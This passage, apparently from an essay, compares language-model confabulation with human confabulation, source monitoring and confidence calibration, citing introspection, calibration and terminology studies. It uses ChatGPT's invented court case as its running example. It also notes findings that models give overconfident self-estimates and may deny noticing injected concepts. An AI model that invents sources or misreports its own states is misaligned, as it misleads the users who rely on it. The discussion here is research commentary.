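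This resembles source monitoring in people, including the way it fails. The invented reasons also resemble those people gave for choosing a photograph they had rejected. Claude usually noticed the switch when its internal numbers were left alone, while people missed most of theirs. But a random word is much easier to spot than a second photograph of a woman's face, so this doesn't show that Claude is better at the task.

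This ability lets a model distinguish words it was about to write from words someone else inserted. It wouldn't have exposed *Varghese*, because ChatGPT produced that name itself. A model could pass Lindsey's test perfectly and still accept every case it had invented. A lawyer needs a check on whether the case came from something the model had read, which is closer to the recognition signals that Ferrando and colleagues found.

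Lindsey calls these abilities "highly unreliable". In another test, Lindsey added a concept's pattern to the model's internal numbers and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even at the best settings.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated this test on Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts. Both sometimes detected an injection, and there were no false alarms in 80 runs without one. But some of the apparent detection may only be a tendency to answer yes. Injections at some layers also made the models more likely to agree to control questions, such as whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though never as often as to the real question.

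Training affects this ability a great deal. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model first detected a moderate share of injections with almost no false alarms after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Removing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests increased detection further. The researchers suspect that refusal training teaches models to deny having internal states. If so, a model's denial that it noticed an injection is weak evidence that it didn't.

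### Confidence in the answer

Psychologists judge confidence in two ways. Calibration measures how well a person's overall level of confidence matches their accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. Sensitivity measures whether they are more confident when right than when wrong. A person can be good at one and poor at the other.

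Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks, including identifying 20 rough sketches, as in Pictionary, and answering 22 two-option trivia questions. Both predicted their score before each task and estimated it afterwards, without having seen the correct answers. The table gives the averages.

| Task | Who | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
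|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
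| 22 trivia questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini recognized about one of the 20 sketches but afterwards estimated that it had recognized more than 14. People estimated their scores more accurately after doing the task than before. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how the task felt, such as how hard it was to think of an answer, and that models lack this experience.

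The trivia results fit that explanation less well. People's estimates didn't improve, and their confidence in individual answers was unrelated to whether they were right. Both Claude models' estimates improved, and Haiku's improved again in a later task. Across all five of the study's tasks, the chatbots' estimates of their scores were more accurate than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, about as accurate in four and less accurate in seven. These models are now old, but their results show that people don't always judge their own answers better.

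In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for people, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely than GPT-4's did. They gave 60 questions about Japan to 87 people and ran the same questions through GPT-4 87 times. Without answer options, people got 52% right and were 56% confident on average, while GPT-4 got 78% right and was 93% confident. On two-option questions, people got 73% right with 72% confidence, and GPT-4 got 87% right with 95% confidence. GPT-4's confidence hardly changed as the questions got harder. But 87 runs of one old model are not equivalent to a sample of 87 different people, and we can learn little from them about newer models.

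Even a model that is less confident on harder questions may not be judging its own knowledge. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, including one on legal reasoning. If these answers reflected each model's own abilities, then when one model answered yes and another no, the one that answered yes should do better on that question. It did only slightly better, and the advantage disappeared once they accounted for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models mostly seemed to agree on which questions are hard and to differ in how readily they answered yes.

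For a lawyer, this would mean that a model may well be cautious about obscure cases in general but unable to tell which ones it has memorized. But the study had no human participants, and people also judge difficulty partly by how hard a question looks. The study also covers only what models state. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple program using surface features of the models' written reasoning predicted success better than the models' own yes-or-no answers did, so the reasoning contained information that those answers didn't reflect.

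*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested models that could either answer a question themselves or delegate it. In most cases, their choices tracked their internal uncertainty more closely than their stated confidence did, while stated confidence depended more on how difficult a question looked. Delegating when uncertain is a limited form of the control that Koriat and Goldsmith's students used when they withheld doubtful answers. Models therefore monitor their answers to some degree, and how they differ from people depends on the task, the model and how researchers measure the difference.

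### What "I don't know" costs

A person who answers "I don't know" may feel foolish, disappoint the interviewer or lose money. The person faces these consequences when the question is asked and can respond to them at once, as Koriat and Goldsmith's students did when mistakes became more expensive.

A model is not penalized for abstaining when a user asks it a question. Its training, including scoring that rewards guesses, has already determined how likely it is to abstain. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training on human feedback also made GPT-4's answer probabilities match its accuracy less closely, possibly because the reward models used in such training tend to favor confident replies.

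The difference between a pressed model and a pressed person isn't permanent, because developers can change how models are scored. Users can also change some models' behavior by telling them not to guess. People vary too, and an interviewer can take away the option of saying "I don't know" by refusing to accept it. ChatGPT produced the opinion after one polite request from Schwartz, without that kind of pressure.

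### What remains afterwards

A person can come to remember an invention as part of the event, as many of Chrobak and Zaragoza's participants apparently did.

An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, and the next user's conversation starts without the fake case in its context. The text can remain elsewhere, as *Varghese* did in a court filing, and the original user may go on believing it. Developers may also train later models on such text.

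Products that save memories reduce the difference. The psychiatry paper *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes these memories as explicit notes that the user controls and that the model doesn't combine into a continuously updated picture of itself. If the software saved a note that the user's case relies on *Varghese*, the note would enter the context of later conversations without the exchange that produced it. The model would then be somewhat like a witness who remembers the story but not the pressure to invent it. Unlike the witness, the model would lose the error as soon as someone deleted the note.

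### What to call it

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that models' false statements are confabulations and that people produce them all the time. His favorite example is the critic Gary Marcus. Hinton says Marcus thinks neural networks paste together text from the web, and he calls that description a confabulation because the networks store weights, not text.

*Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* replies that human errors are very different and that people rarely make things up, apart from hallucinations in disorders such as schizophrenia. Marcus adds that he has never met anyone who would invent something like a pet chicken called Henrietta for him, except as a joke.

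Both sides overstate their case. Hinton's example is a poor one because a mistaken theory of neural networks is not an invented event. But people do sometimes behave as the models do. The patient H.W. invented adoptions, and healthy people have claimed to know towns that don't exist. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* argues that both fill gaps and keep a story coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Even the behavior matches only partly, since most confabulating patients answered few or no questions about things that don't exist.

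In *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023), Smith, Greaves and Panch prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because a hallucination is a false perception and a model doesn't perceive anything. They also think the word avoids implying that the model is conscious. However, they define confabulation as producing a false memory without intent to deceive, and a model that invents a court case has no memory of an event that it could get wrong.

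They also liken models to a left hemisphere that has lost the right hemisphere's sense of context. This fits the clinical evidence poorly, because Moscovitch and Schnider both point to the frontal lobes.

Some philosophers instead call the output "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for whether it is true. They argue that if a model has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth, and if it has some, they come from a design meant to produce convincing text, with accuracy as a by-product. The word applies to true statements as well as false ones, since the same process produces both. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's idea doesn't fit a system that isn't an agent.

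A stronger objection is that "indifferent to the truth" is a poor guide to when a model will invent something. Experiments show that a model's internal signals of whether it recognizes a subject can affect whether it declines to answer. Developers can also reward accuracy, though neither fact means the model cares about truth.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words, even as metaphors, because none of them helps us understand why chatbots make factual mistakes. The narrower definition in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* avoids some of this problem, since anyone can test whether an answer is arbitrary by asking again. But it would leave out some fake cases. If a model described the nonexistent Eleventh Circuit decision *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* the same way every time, its answer would not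 be a confabulation by that definition.
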